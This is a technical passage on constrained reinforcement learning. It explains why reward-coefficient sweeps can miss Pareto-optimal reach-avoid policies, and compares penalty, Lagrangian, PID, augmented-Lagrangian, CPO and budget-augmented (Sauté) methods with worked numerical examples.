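A coefficient sweep optimises only the quantities summed in its reward. Given convexity and perfect training, it traces the whole front for those quantities, but not necessarily for any other pair of scores. Experimenters report the reach rate and the undiscounted cost, whereas PPO maximises a discounted bonus minus a discounted cost, often with extra terms for time or distance. Even a perfectly trained sweep can therefore miss a policy that is better on both reported scores. Pan and colleagues criticise scalarised rewards on this ground, arguing that including arrival in the return obscures what the learned values mean and that such surrogates generally don't preserve the original problem's structure. Some of these mismatches are easy to repair.

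### Goals with different bonuses

An example from So and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand. An episode starts in state A or state B with equal probability and lasts one step. From A, going left reaches one goal at a cost of 10, and going right reaches another at a cost of 20. From B, going left reaches a third goal at a cost of 30, and going right reaches no goal but has zero cost. The lowest-cost policy that reaches a goal from both states is to go left in each, which gives an average cost of 20 and a reach rate of 1.

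The three goals give rewards of 10, 20 and 20, so from A the goal with the higher cost also gives the higher reward. With a cost weight $w$, going left from A is worth $10 - 10w$ and going right is worth $20 - 20w$, so left is better only if $w > 1$. From B, going left is worth $20 - 30w$ and going right is worth 0, so left is better only if $w < 2/3$. The best policy goes left from both A and B, but no value of $w$ meets both conditions.

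| Cost weight | From A | From B | Average reward | Average cost | Reach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | right | left | 20 | 25 | 1 |
| 2/3 to 1 | right | right | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Above 1 | left | right | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| None | left | left | 15 | 20 | 1 |

On a plot of reach rate against cost, the missing policy is well above the line joining the swept policies, which passes through 0.875 at cost 20. The sweep covers every weight and solves each problem exactly, so neither a coarse grid nor failed training explains the omission. On a plot of reward against cost, however, the missing policy is below the line joining the first two rows of the table. Mixing those two policies gives an average reward of 16.67 at cost 20, compared with 15 for the missing policy, which is therefore not optimal at any weight.

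Replacing the weight with a cost limit does not help. With a limit of 20 on the average cost, the policy with the highest reward always goes right from A and goes left from B with probability 2/3. It has the same average cost as the policy that always arrives, but it arrives in only five-sixths of episodes. The reward given by So and colleagues, 23.33, leaves out the one-half probability of starting in B. The correct figure is $0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times \tfrac23 \times 20 = 16.67$, which is still more than 15, so their conclusion holds.

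They add that a designer could choose rewards that favour the best policy only by knowing that policy beforehand. They do not check the case where every goal gives the same reward $R$. Going left from A is then better for any positive weight, and going left from B is better whenever $w < R/30$. Any weight between 0 and $R/30$ therefore produces the optimum, and so does a cost limit of 20. The designer does not need to know the best route to set these rewards, and only has to decide to count all arrivals equally, as the reach rate already does.

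The failure therefore comes from the unequal goal rewards. It does not carry over to the main experiments, where So and colleagues give the same bonus of 20 at every goal state in most tasks, although bonuses that are set equal can become unequal in training.

### Discounting and the slow route

A bonus $R$ at step $T$ adds only $\gamma^T R$ to the discounted return, so a controller that takes longer to reach the same goal gets less return from it. This matters for the pendulum because the low-cost way to swing it up is slow. So and colleagues found that RC-PPO pumps energy into the rod over a longer time and reaches the top at an average cost of 35.3. PPO with $\beta = 0.1$ also reached the top in every test, at a cost of 97.7.

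A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows when discounting alone could rule out the slow route. Round the costs to 35 and 98, and assume that the fast route takes 50 steps. The step counts are illustrative, not measured. Leave the costs undiscounted for now, as they are in the reported score. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a slow route of 100 steps, the three options are worth

$$\text{idle: } 0, \qquad \text{slow: } 0.366R - 35\beta, \qquad \text{fast: } 0.605R - 98\beta .$$

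The slow route beats staying idle if $R/\beta$ is above about 96 and beats the fast route if $R/\beta$ is below about 264, so any ratio in between selects it. If the slow route takes 200 steps, its bonus shrinks to $0.134R$. It then beats idling only at ratios above 261 and the fast route only at ratios below 134, so no ratio selects it. The sweep switches from idling to the fast route at a ratio of about 162, although the slow route arrives just as reliably for about a third of the cost.

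PPO discounts the costs too, and this partly offsets the effect, because the slow route pays later. If each route spreads its cost evenly over its steps, the discounted costs are about 77 for the fast route, 22 for the slow route of 100 steps and 15 for the one of 200. The ranges of $R/\beta$ that select the slow route become:

| Length of slow route | Costs undiscounted | Costs discounted |
|---|---|---|
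| 100 steps | 96 to 264 | 61 to 231 |
| 200 steps | none | 113 to 132 |

When discounting applies to everything, some coefficients do select the slow route of 200 steps, but their range is so narrow that a grid with coefficients ten times apart could easily skip it. With a bonus of 20 and $\beta = 0.1$, as in the main comparison, the ratio of bonus to $\beta$ is 200. At that ratio, the trained reward favours the slow route if it takes 100 steps and the fast route if the slow one takes 200, however the costs are counted. Whether discounting alone could explain PPO's extra energy use therefore depends on how long the low-energy swing takes.

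Discounting also biases the reward towards policies that incur costs later. Suppose two routes both arrive at step 100. One uses 35 units of energy spread evenly over its first ten steps, and the other uses 40 spread evenly over its last ten. With a discount factor of 0.99, their discounted costs are about 33.5 and 15.5, so the second route gets the higher reward despite using more energy.

A higher discount factor reduces the problem. With costs undiscounted, some ratio selects the slow route as long as it takes fewer than $\ln(98/35)/(-\ln\gamma)$ more steps than the fast one, which is about 102 extra steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 1,029 at $\gamma = 0.999$. For any $\gamma$ below 1, though, no ratio selects the slow route if the detour is long enough. Pan and colleagues find the same shrinkage when they estimate reach-avoid probabilities with discounted values. A successful run of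 $T$ steps contributes only $\gamma^T$ of its full value, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a policy certain to arrive at step 200 gets an estimate of 0.134. They conclude that tuning $\gamma$ alone cannot remove the effect.

### Charging for time

A controller that sees a reward only at the goal may learn to do nothing, and a common remedy is to charge it for every step it spends elsewhere. In their grid search, So and colleagues use the reward

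$$R\,\mathbf 1[x \in \mathcal G] \;-\; P\,\mathbf 1[x \notin \mathcal G] \;-\; \beta\, c(x,u),$$

where $P$ is the charge per step. Without discounting, a run that arrives after $T$ steps pays $PT$, so the reward now trades off three quantities while the plot shows two. In the pendulum illustration, the slow route of 100 steps saves 63 units of energy cost and takes 50 steps longer. It beats the fast route only if $50P < 63\beta$, that is, if $P < 1.26\beta$. At 200 steps the condition is $P < 0.42\beta$. Raising the goal bonus makes no difference here, because both routes collect it in full.

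With discounting, the charge turns into something simpler. If the episode ends on arrival and has no time limit, bonus and charges together come to

$$\gamma^T R - P\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t \;=\; \gamma^T\Big(R + \frac{P}{1-\gamma}\Big) - \frac{P}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which one is best. A penalty of $P$ per step is therefore equivalent to increasing the bonus by $100P$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. A bonus of 20 acts like a bonus of 120 with a penalty of 1, and like a bonus of 1,020 with a penalty of 10. A grid over $R$, $P$ and $\beta$ therefore varies only one effective number, $(R + 100P)/\beta$, and many of its cells are nearly identical. Large step penalties also push that number above the range in which the slow route is best. With a time limit, the equivalence is no longer exact, because a run that never arrives stops incurring the penalty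 at the limit.

If a crash ends the episode, crashing avoids all the remaining per-step penalties. A controller that cannot reach the goal accumulates a discounted penalty of $100P$ by staying safe. With $P = 1$, an immediate crash therefore gives a higher return whenever the crash penalty is below 100.

Some added terms can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In another set of comparisons, So and colleagues help the baseline methods by adding $\gamma\phi(x_{t+1}) - \phi(x_t)$ to the reward at each step, where $\phi$ depends on the distance to the goal. Over a whole run these terms cancel in pairs and leave $\gamma^T\phi(x_T) - \phi(x_0)$. The policy has no influence on the starting state, and if $\phi$ is zero at the goal, $\gamma^T\phi(x_T)$ is zero on arrival. If $\phi$ is not zero at the goal, $\gamma^T\phi(x_T)$ acts as one more discounted bonus or penalty.

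In some tasks, taking longer does add to the cost. The quadrotor task includes a constant power draw in its cost, since a hovering aircraft uses its battery even when it makes no progress. In that task, RC-PPO learned to move downwind at first, and arrived sooner and at lower cost. A time penalty does much less harm in a task like this than in the pendulum task.

### A requirement for every starting state

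The reach rate and the expected return are both averages over starting states, so either can be good even if the controller often fails from some of those states. Pan and colleagues' threshold $p$ is stricter because it applies separately to every state from which some policy can meet it.

An invented example shows how much the two requirements can differ. A warehouse cart starts in aisle A or aisle B with equal probability. From A, it can reach the dock with probability 0.5 at no cost, 0.95 at a cost of 10, or 0.99 at a cost of 18. From B, it can reach the dock with probability 0.5 at no cost or 0.95 at a cost of 100. If the operator wants a probability of at least 0.95 from both aisles, the lowest-cost solution has a cost of 10 from A and 100 from B, for an average cost of 55 and a reach rate of 0.95.

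Suppose a sweep maximises reach probability minus $\lambda$ times cost. From A, going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.04 to the reach probability for 8 more units of cost, or 0.005 per unit, so the cart chooses 0.95 only if $\lambda > 0.005$. From B, the higher-cost option adds 0.45 for 100 more units, or 0.0045 per unit, so the cart takes it only if $\lambda < 0.0045$. No single weight produces both choices. When $\lambda$ is below 0.0045, the sweep returns a policy with average cost 59 and reach rate 0.97. Just above 0.0045, the cart no longer takes the higher-cost option in aisle B, and the averages drop to 9 and 0.745.

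The line joining these two points passes through 0.952 at cost 55. The solution the operator wants, at 0.95, is just below it, so someone comparing fronts on a plot of averages would discard it in favour of a random choice between the two swept policies. That mixture follows the higher-cost policy 92 per cent of the time. It reaches the dock with probability 0.99 from A, which is more than the operator asked for, but only 0.914 from B, which violates the requirement.

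However, the sweep does produce the wanted behaviour from each start, with a weight of 0.01 from A and 0.001 from B. An operator can recover the exact solution by evaluating every swept policy separately from each start and picking the lowest-cost one that meets the threshold there. The same method works for the example with unequal goal rewards, where a weight above 1 sends the controller left from A and a weight below 2/3 sends it left from B. This is easy with two starts, but a continuum of starting angles requires a reliable estimate of each policy's cost and reach probability at every angle.

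A similar remedy, described by So and colleagues, is to set a separate cost limit for each starting state. In their example, a limit of 10 for A and at least 30 for B restores the optimum. Setting such limits by hand would require knowing the lowest successful cost from every state. They interpret RC-PPO as finding the best limit for each starting state automatically.

### Dead ends and the price of failure

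Researchers in automated planning, who usually compute policies from a known model of the environment, have studied the *stochastic shortest path* problem, which is closely related to the reach-avoid task. The aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, assuming that some policy is certain to reach it. A *dead end* is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. If every policy risks entering a dead end, and time spent there keeps adding cost, then every policy has infinite expected cost, and expected cost cannot be used to rank them.

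*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two ways to handle dead ends. The first assigns failure a finite penalty $D$ and minimises expected cost including that penalty. This suits a traveller who might miss a concert, since the loss is roughly the price of the ticket. The second treats failure as infinitely bad, as for climbers on Mount Everest. The planner first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, then minimises cost among the policies that achieve that maximum.

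A finite penalty $D$ for reaching a dead end can rank a state with some chance of success below one with none. Suppose $D = 100$ and the only action in some state costs 10.1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1, leading to a dead end otherwise. The state's expected cost is $10.1 + 0.9 \times 100 = 100.1$, which is worse than the dead end's 100. Raising $D$ need not help, because another action can cost enough to cause the same problem at the new value. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the controller give up in any state for a penalty of $D$. A goal bonus $R$ in a reward that weights cost by $\beta$ also sets a finite penalty for failure. Without discounting, a failed run forgoes $R$, which is worth $R/\beta$ units of cost, so sweeping $\beta$ varies that penalty.

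When the penalty for dead ends is low, the reach rate can take almost any value. In another of Kolobov and colleagues' examples, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while the other costs 1 and ends in a dead end half the time. With a penalty of $D = 4$, both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner may return either, with a reach rate of 1 or 0.5. When $D$ is above 4, the reliable action has the lower expected cost.

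Planning criteria also differ in which costs they count. The infinite-penalty criterion of Kolobov and colleagues counts only the cost of runs that reach the goal, as does the criterion of Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*. Trevizan et al. (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, also put the probability of reaching the goal first, but they include the cost of failed runs up to the moment when the goal becomes unreachable. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes the action that makes this possible, which ends a run once it has entered a dead end.

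The choice of which runs to average cost over can decide which policies are on the Pareto front. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) compares a safe policy that always reaches the goal at cost 20 with a risky one that reaches it 40 per cent of the time at cost 25 and otherwise fails early at cost 5. With a failure penalty of 10, the risky policy has an expected cost of $0.4 \times 25 + 0.6 \times 15 = 19$, so the planner prefers it, even though it is less reliable and has a higher cost when it succeeds. The planner prefers the safe policy once the penalty exceeds about 11.7. Without the penalty, the risky policy's mean cost over all runs is 13, against 20 for the safe policy, but the safe policy has the higher reach rate, so neither dominates. Over successful runs only, the risky policy's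 mean cost is 25, so the safe policy dominates.

Roche and colleagues also tested whether adding an explicit threshold on the success probability fixes the problem when the failure penalty stays in the objective. In their benchmark, a car may get a flat tyre and have no spare. With a penalty of 100, the car was certain to arrive whatever the threshold. With a penalty of 50, the success probability was about 0.94 even for thresholds as low as 0.15. At the larger penalties, then, the success probability depended on the penalty and hardly on the threshold.

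Their own method minimises the average cost of successful runs subject to the threshold, and it cut that cost by up to 60 per cent compared with the safest policy. This objective is the total cost of successful runs divided by the probability of success, a ratio that no sum of per-step rewards can express in general. Their algorithm scores an arrival by its total cost minus a fixed level, and a failure as zero, with lower scores being better. Once a run's cost exceeds that level, failing therefore scores better than arriving. An operator who prefers a high-cost arrival to a crash should be wary of combining this objective with a low threshold.

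Discounting also makes the cost of a dead end finite, and it implicitly sets the penalty for failure. If a dead end costs $\alpha$ per step for ever, its discounted cost is $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Teichteil-Königsbuch found that standard planners recovered the safest and lowest-cost policy on the tyre benchmark with any $\gamma$ above 0.95, and on a block-stacking benchmark with any $\gamma$ above 0.3, though nobody could have known these thresholds beforehand.

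He then built a grid world in which the dead ends cost different amounts. A door that closed on the more reliable route added 3 to the cost of every later move, compared with only 1 on the riskier route. Even with $\gamma$ above 0.99, the standard planners did not achieve the highest possible probability of reaching the goal. Unequal dead-end costs thus cause the same problem as unequal goal rewards.

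### When a large enough penalty is exact

If all failures carry the same penalty, a high enough penalty gives exactly the desired policy. Kolobov and colleagues prove that for finite problems there is a threshold above which the finite-penalty problem has the same optimal policies as the infinite-penalty one. They know of no principled way to find the threshold, but guessing worked well in practice. On all 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 gave a policy that was optimal under both criteria, and solving the problem with this penalty was at least ten times as fast as solving the two-stage problem directly. For a sweep, this means that in a finite problem without discounting and with equal goal bonuses, any ratio $R/\beta$ above some finite value yields the highest reach rate and, among the policies that attain it, the lowest total cost. The cost of a failed run is counted up to the point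 where the agent gives up.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a similar result for safety with discounting, in systems without random disturbances. They ask when a penalty for entering the unsafe set makes every optimal controller safe from all starts where safety is possible, and also the best among safe controllers. A finite penalty suffices, and larger ones work too, provided that a doomed system always fails within some fixed number of steps $T_f$. A car sliding on ice towards a wall is doomed some time before it hits anything. If the ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, their formula implies that any penalty above

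$$\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left(\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

is large enough. The first term in the bracket is the most reward that a doomed controller can still collect, and the second allows for what it gains by the fatal action itself. The factor in front is there because the penalty arrives late and discounting has shrunk it by then. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the expression is about 13 for $T_f = 10$, 177 for $T_f = 100$ and 655 for $T_f = 200$. A smaller penalty may also work, since this is only a sufficient value.

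Raising the penalty for failure cannot change the ranking of safe controllers, because they never incur it. Raising a discounted bonus for arrival, however, increasingly favours faster controllers, because they collect it sooner. In the pendulum illustration with undiscounted costs, the slow route of 100 steps loses to the fast one at every ratio above 264. An engineer who raises the bonus to correct a low reach rate may therefore get a controller that always arrives but no longer takes the lower-cost route. One repair would be to replace the bonus with a penalty, applied at a fixed deadline to any run that has not yet arrived. Runs that meet the deadline would then avoid the penalty however late they arrive, although the controller would need to know the time.

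Exactness also requires the target to be an extreme, such as zero risk or the highest possible reach rate. Massiani and colleagues show that when the permitted risk is in between, a fixed penalty cannot single out a policy partway along a straight edge of the front, because the policies there either tie or lose to one at an end of the edge. In their example, the best policy takes a risky reward with probability 0.1, but every penalty except one makes the controller take it always or never. A required reach rate of 95 per cent, where 99 is possible, is also an intermediate target.

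Penalising only the *excess* over a limit can avoid the tie. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions when the penalty factor is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. In Szepesvári's two-state problem, the right multiplier is 1, and a policy violates the constraint when $0.75p - 0.5$ is negative. If the penalty subtracts $\kappa$ times the shortfall from the objective only in that case, the unique best choice for any $\kappa$ above 1 is the constrained optimum, $p = 2/3$. At exactly $\kappa = 1$, all smaller values of $p$ tie with it although they violate the constraint, so the factor should be strictly larger than the multiplier.

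The penalty needs its sharp corner at the limit. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes another algorithm for safe reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties, such as squared ones, typically become exact only as the coefficient goes to infinity. In the two-state problem, a squared penalty leaves a shortfall of $1/(2\kappa)$, which is 0.05 at $\kappa = 10$. An engineer also cannot put a penalty on the excess into an ordinary per-step reward, because the excess depends on the policy's expected total, which cannot be determined from a single step. A sweep over reward coefficients therefore does not include such a penalty, no matter how fine the sweep is.

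Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems in practice, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. *CSPO* adds that large coefficients amplify noise in the gradient estimates and can make the trained policy overly cautious.

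## How constrained training methods set the trade-off

Specialists in multi-objective optimisation use the name *epsilon-constraint method* for limiting one score and improving the other as far as the limit allows. Epsilon is their symbol for the limit. Ramirez and colleagues recall that the method reaches every Pareto-optimal trade-off, including those that weighted sums miss.

Any point on the front, with cost $C^*$ and success rate $P^*$, solves the constrained problem with cost limit $C^*$, whatever the shape of the attainable set. A policy that met this limit and succeeded more often would dominate the point, which is impossible for a point on the front. If the idle, gentle and hard pendulum controllers are the only ones available, a cost limit of 20 rules out the hard controller and selects the gentle one, which no weight could select.

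The limit has to be well chosen, though. Suppose a fourth controller also succeeds in 90 per cent of episodes, at a cost of 60. Under a limit of 60, an algorithm may return either this controller or the hard controller, which succeeds equally often at a cost of 40. A limit that no policy can meet also destabilises training, as So and colleagues warn. They tried three cost limits for their constrained baselines. Pan and colleagues set the limit for their constrained baselines to the average cost that their own algorithm, RAPCPO, had achieved, a number that an engineer without RAPCPO would not have.

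The minimum-cost reach-avoid problem does not have this difficulty, because it limits the chance of failure instead of the cost. But most constrained algorithms cannot handle the problem in this form, so experimenters give them the version with a cost limit.

### The Lagrangian loop

The commonest way to enforce a cost limit $d$ alternates two steps. The policy step improves the policy on the weighted reward $r - \lambda_k c$, exactly as ordinary PPO would. The multiplier step then compares the policy's cost with the limit:

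$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier rises or falls. With $\eta = 0$ the multiplier stays fixed, and the loop becomes one run of a coefficient sweep. Ramirez and colleagues point out that the choice of a fixed coefficient determines which problem the algorithm solves, while $\eta$ affects only how well it solves the problem.

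Each policy step still maximises a weighted sum, so it has the same limitations. Suppose the three pendulum controllers have a cost limit of 20, $\eta = 0.00015$, and each policy step finds the best controller for the current multiplier. At $\lambda = 0$ the hard controller is best. Its cost exceeds the limit by 20, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.003. After seven such steps $\lambda$ is 0.021, and the idle controller becomes the best. Its cost is 20 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls back to 0.018 and the hard controller is best again. The loop then alternates between these two and never selects the gentle controller. Depending on when training stops, the result is either a controller whose cost is twice the limit or one that succeeds in a tenth of episodes.

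Averaged over many iterations, though, the loop's policies have a cost of 20 and a success rate of 0.5, which is the best that a mixture can do. Many convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods establish this kind of average result. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all those the algorithm has produced. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, and the one drawn may badly violate the constraint, so practitioners deploy the last policy and give up the guarantee. Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't restore it, because, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) notes, the average has to be over the policies themselves.

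### Damping the multiplier

The multiplier can also oscillate when there are no ties, because it reacts late. It keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit, and the policy then overcorrects. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The usual multiplier update is an *integral* controller, which responds only to the accumulated error. When badly tuned, such a controller typically oscillates, in this case with the cost and the multiplier a quarter of a cycle apart.

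They added the two other terms of a standard PID controller. With $\Delta_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ for the current excess, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D \max(0,\ J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{k-1}))\big),$$

where $I_k$ is the running sum of the excesses, held at zero or above. The proportional term $K_P$ reacts to a violation at once. The derivative term $K_D$ reacts to a rising cost even before it reaches the limit, and ignores a falling one. The integral term is still necessary, since without it a steady violation could persist. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives back the ordinary Lagrangian method.

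The effect of the proportional term is easiest to see with a single variable $x$. Let $f$ be the objective to minimise and $g$ the excess over the limit. If $x$ follows the gradient of $f + \lambda g$ while $\lambda$ changes at the rate $\alpha g + \beta \dot g$, then

$$\ddot x + \big(f'' + \lambda g'' + \beta (g')^2\big)\,\dot x + \alpha\, g\, g' = 0.$$

This is the equation of a spring with friction, and the expression in brackets is the friction. The proportional term contributes $\beta (g')^2$, which is never negative.

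In the earlier problem of minimising $\cos x$ with $\sin x \le 0.6$, the friction at the constrained solution is $-0.8 - 0.75 \times 0.6 = -1.25$ without the proportional term. Negative friction makes small disturbances grow, so the plain loop moves away from the solution. The proportional term adds $0.64\beta$, so any $\beta$ above about 1.95 makes the solution stable. Ramirez and colleagues used a controller of this kind on the problem and recovered the constrained solution at every limit they tried, provided the damping coefficient was large enough. The loop succeeds where fixed penalties fail because it takes only a small gradient step at each value of the multiplier. If it fully minimised the weighted sum each time, it would jump between the two endpoints. A Lagrangian method therefore shares the limitations of weighted sums only to the extent that it fully solves each weighted problem.

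Stooke and colleagues tested the controller with PPO in simulation. In one task, a four-legged robot had to walk to a series of goals among hazards. With integral control alone, a faster multiplier removed the oscillations but reduced the return, because the weight on the cost swung between extremes. When they added proportional control, costs stayed steady and returns stayed high over roughly a thousandfold range of $K_I$. However, *Saute RL* (2022), which introduces a rival method, reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning.

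The controller's settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If an engineer multiplies every reward by ten, the right multiplier becomes ten times as large, and a controller tuned for the old scale takes longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues removed this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Learning was then almost identical for reward scales from 0.1 to 10.

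### Getting a usable final policy

Lu and colleagues want the last policy itself to be good, so that nobody has to store or mix old ones. They use the *augmented Lagrangian*, a classic method that adds a squared penalty to the multiplier term. For a constraint that $V_c(\pi)$ must be at least $b$, the policy step maximises

$$V_r(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\max\Big(0,\ b + \frac{\lambda}{\beta} - V_c(\pi)\Big)^2,$$

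up to a term that does not depend on the policy. The multiplier then rises by $\beta/2$ times any remaining shortfall.

In Szepesvári's two-state problem, the right multiplier is 1, at which all policies tie under the ordinary Lagrangian. With $\beta = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, the augmented objective has its maximum at a shortfall of 0.1. The multiplier then rises to 0.5, which halves the shortfall to 0.05, and then to 0.75, which halves it again. As the updates continue, $\lambda$ converges to 1. There the squared term breaks the tie, so the constrained optimum, staying left with probability $2/3$, is the only maximiser.

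The gradient of the augmented objective is that of a weighted reward with the coefficient $\max(0,\ \lambda + \beta(b - V_c(\pi)))$. This coefficient changes whenever the policy does, so a sweep over fixed coefficients cannot reproduce the method. The term $\beta(b - V_c(\pi))$ acts much like the proportional term in PID control.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and of satisfying the constraint after a number of gradient evaluations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this worst-case bound by 64. They extend the proof to a simple class of parametric policies, but not to neural networks. In continuous control tasks with neural networks, their method performed about as well as CPO and a standard Lagrangian version of PPO.

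### Multipliers as part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and use it. In their example, a robot monitors two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, from a base, $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The optimal policy always chooses between the two available options with equal probability, so the robot spends a third of its time in each of the three locations.

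The base has a reward of 1 per step, and the regions have rewards $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every second step. If the larger is above 1, the best policy stays in that region forever. If both are 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that no linear combination of the rewards induces the desired policy. The weights $(1, 1)$ do make it optimal, but they don't favour it over any other policy.

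Choosing a policy at random once at the start doesn't help here either, because the robot has only one endless run. It could draw "stay in $R_1$" and never visit $R_2$. The robot has to switch during the run, and in the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the multipliers determine when. They train a single policy $\pi(s, \lambda)$ that takes the multipliers as an extra input and maximises the weighted reward for each setting of the multipliers. The multipliers continue to update after training, while the robot works. In the monitoring task, each multiplier then tracks how far the robot has fallen behind on a region. Once the deficit pushes $\lambda_1$ above both 1 and $\lambda_2$, the robot stays in $R_1$ until it has caught up.

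They prove that, if some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin, such a run satisfies the constraints in the long run with probability 1. Its average reward is below the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the multiplier's step size. In their simulation, no individual policy spent the required third of its time in $R_1$, but the average over the run was exactly a third. An ordinary Lagrangian loop, which has to retrain the policy whenever the multiplier changes, responded much more slowly. Its multiplier passed 1 at about iteration 382,000, but the policy's behaviour didn't change until about 390,000.

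The training phase amounts to a coefficient sweep inside one network, and the multiplier update chooses among the resulting policies. This constrained method therefore has no better policies available than a sufficiently fine, well-trained sweep would produce, but it combines them automatically. For a robot that makes many short trips, the guarantee applies only to the average over trips, not to any individual trip.

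Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, replace the multiplier with the running total $z$ of constraint violation. The reward for a step that takes the total from $z$ to $z'$ is

$$r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z'),$$

where $\Phi$ is zero for negative totals, rises quadratically at first and then becomes a straight line. The slope of $\Phi$ acts as the price of further violation, which increases as violations accumulate and then stays constant. The reward function itself never changes during training, which makes the analysis easier. For finitely many states, they prove that after $T$ steps both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly as $\sqrt T$. The best earlier bounds for an efficient algorithm in this setting grew as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps that is the difference between 1,000 and 10,000, constants aside.

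### CPO and a new price at every step

CPO avoids the slow adjustment of a multiplier by solving a small constrained problem at each update. From the current policy $\pi_k$, Achiam and colleagues choose the next one by

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

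Here $A$ and $A_c$ are the advantages for reward and cost. The expectations use states visited by the current policy and actions from the new one, so the algorithm can estimate them without running the new policy. The last condition keeps the new policy inside a *trust region*, where its action probabilities are close to the current policy's. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the surrogates have the same value and gradient at $\pi_k$ as the true return and cost, so they are accurate for small steps.

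CPO solves an approximate version of this problem with linearised objective and constraint. At each update, it computes a new multiplier as part of the solution and then discards it. Achiam and colleagues show the advantage of this over learning the multiplier gradually. In one task, an "ant" robot had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. The Lagrangian loop kept roughly to the limit until the ant learned to run, at around iteration 350, when the cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept simpler robots safe but greatly reduced their return.

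Local steps can also reach solutions that no weighted sum selects. In the cosine problem, the same kind of step, starting at $x = 0.1$, lowers $\cos x$ by moving right until $\sin x$ reaches 0.6 and the constraint blocks further movement. This is the constrained solution, and it lies inside a dent in the trade-off curve. A local method can also stop at a poor solution if the problem has several stopping points.

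CPO's theoretical guarantee is weak. The cost after an update can exceed the limit by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$ this is $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$, far too loose to protect a battery. In the experiments CPO stayed much closer to the limit than that. When an update does leave the policy so far over the limit that no permitted step can fix it, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces the cost. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) objects that such recovery is often difficult and may not work well in practice. The published recovery step also handles only one constraint, while the surrogate problem of So and colleagues has two. Stooke and colleagues cite an earlier comparison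 in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

### A budget that runs down

All the limits so far apply to an average. Sauté, the method of *Saute RL*, applies the limit to each run. It adds the remaining budget $z$ to the state, starting at $d$ and falling with each cost:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c(s_t, a_t).$$

In Yu and colleagues' formulation, the reward is unchanged while the remaining safety budget $z$ is at least zero, and becomes $-\infty$ once $z$ is negative. An ordinary algorithm can then train on a state that includes $z$, without a Lagrange multiplier. The policy can also adapt to its remaining budget, for example by driving more cautiously when little is left.

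On one simulated driving task, the average safety cost was 0.22 with Sauté and 13.7 with the PID Lagrangian method. At least 99 per cent of Sauté runs had no safety cost, while about 1 per cent of PID Lagrangian runs had a cost of 83 or more. The two methods scored similarly on the task itself.

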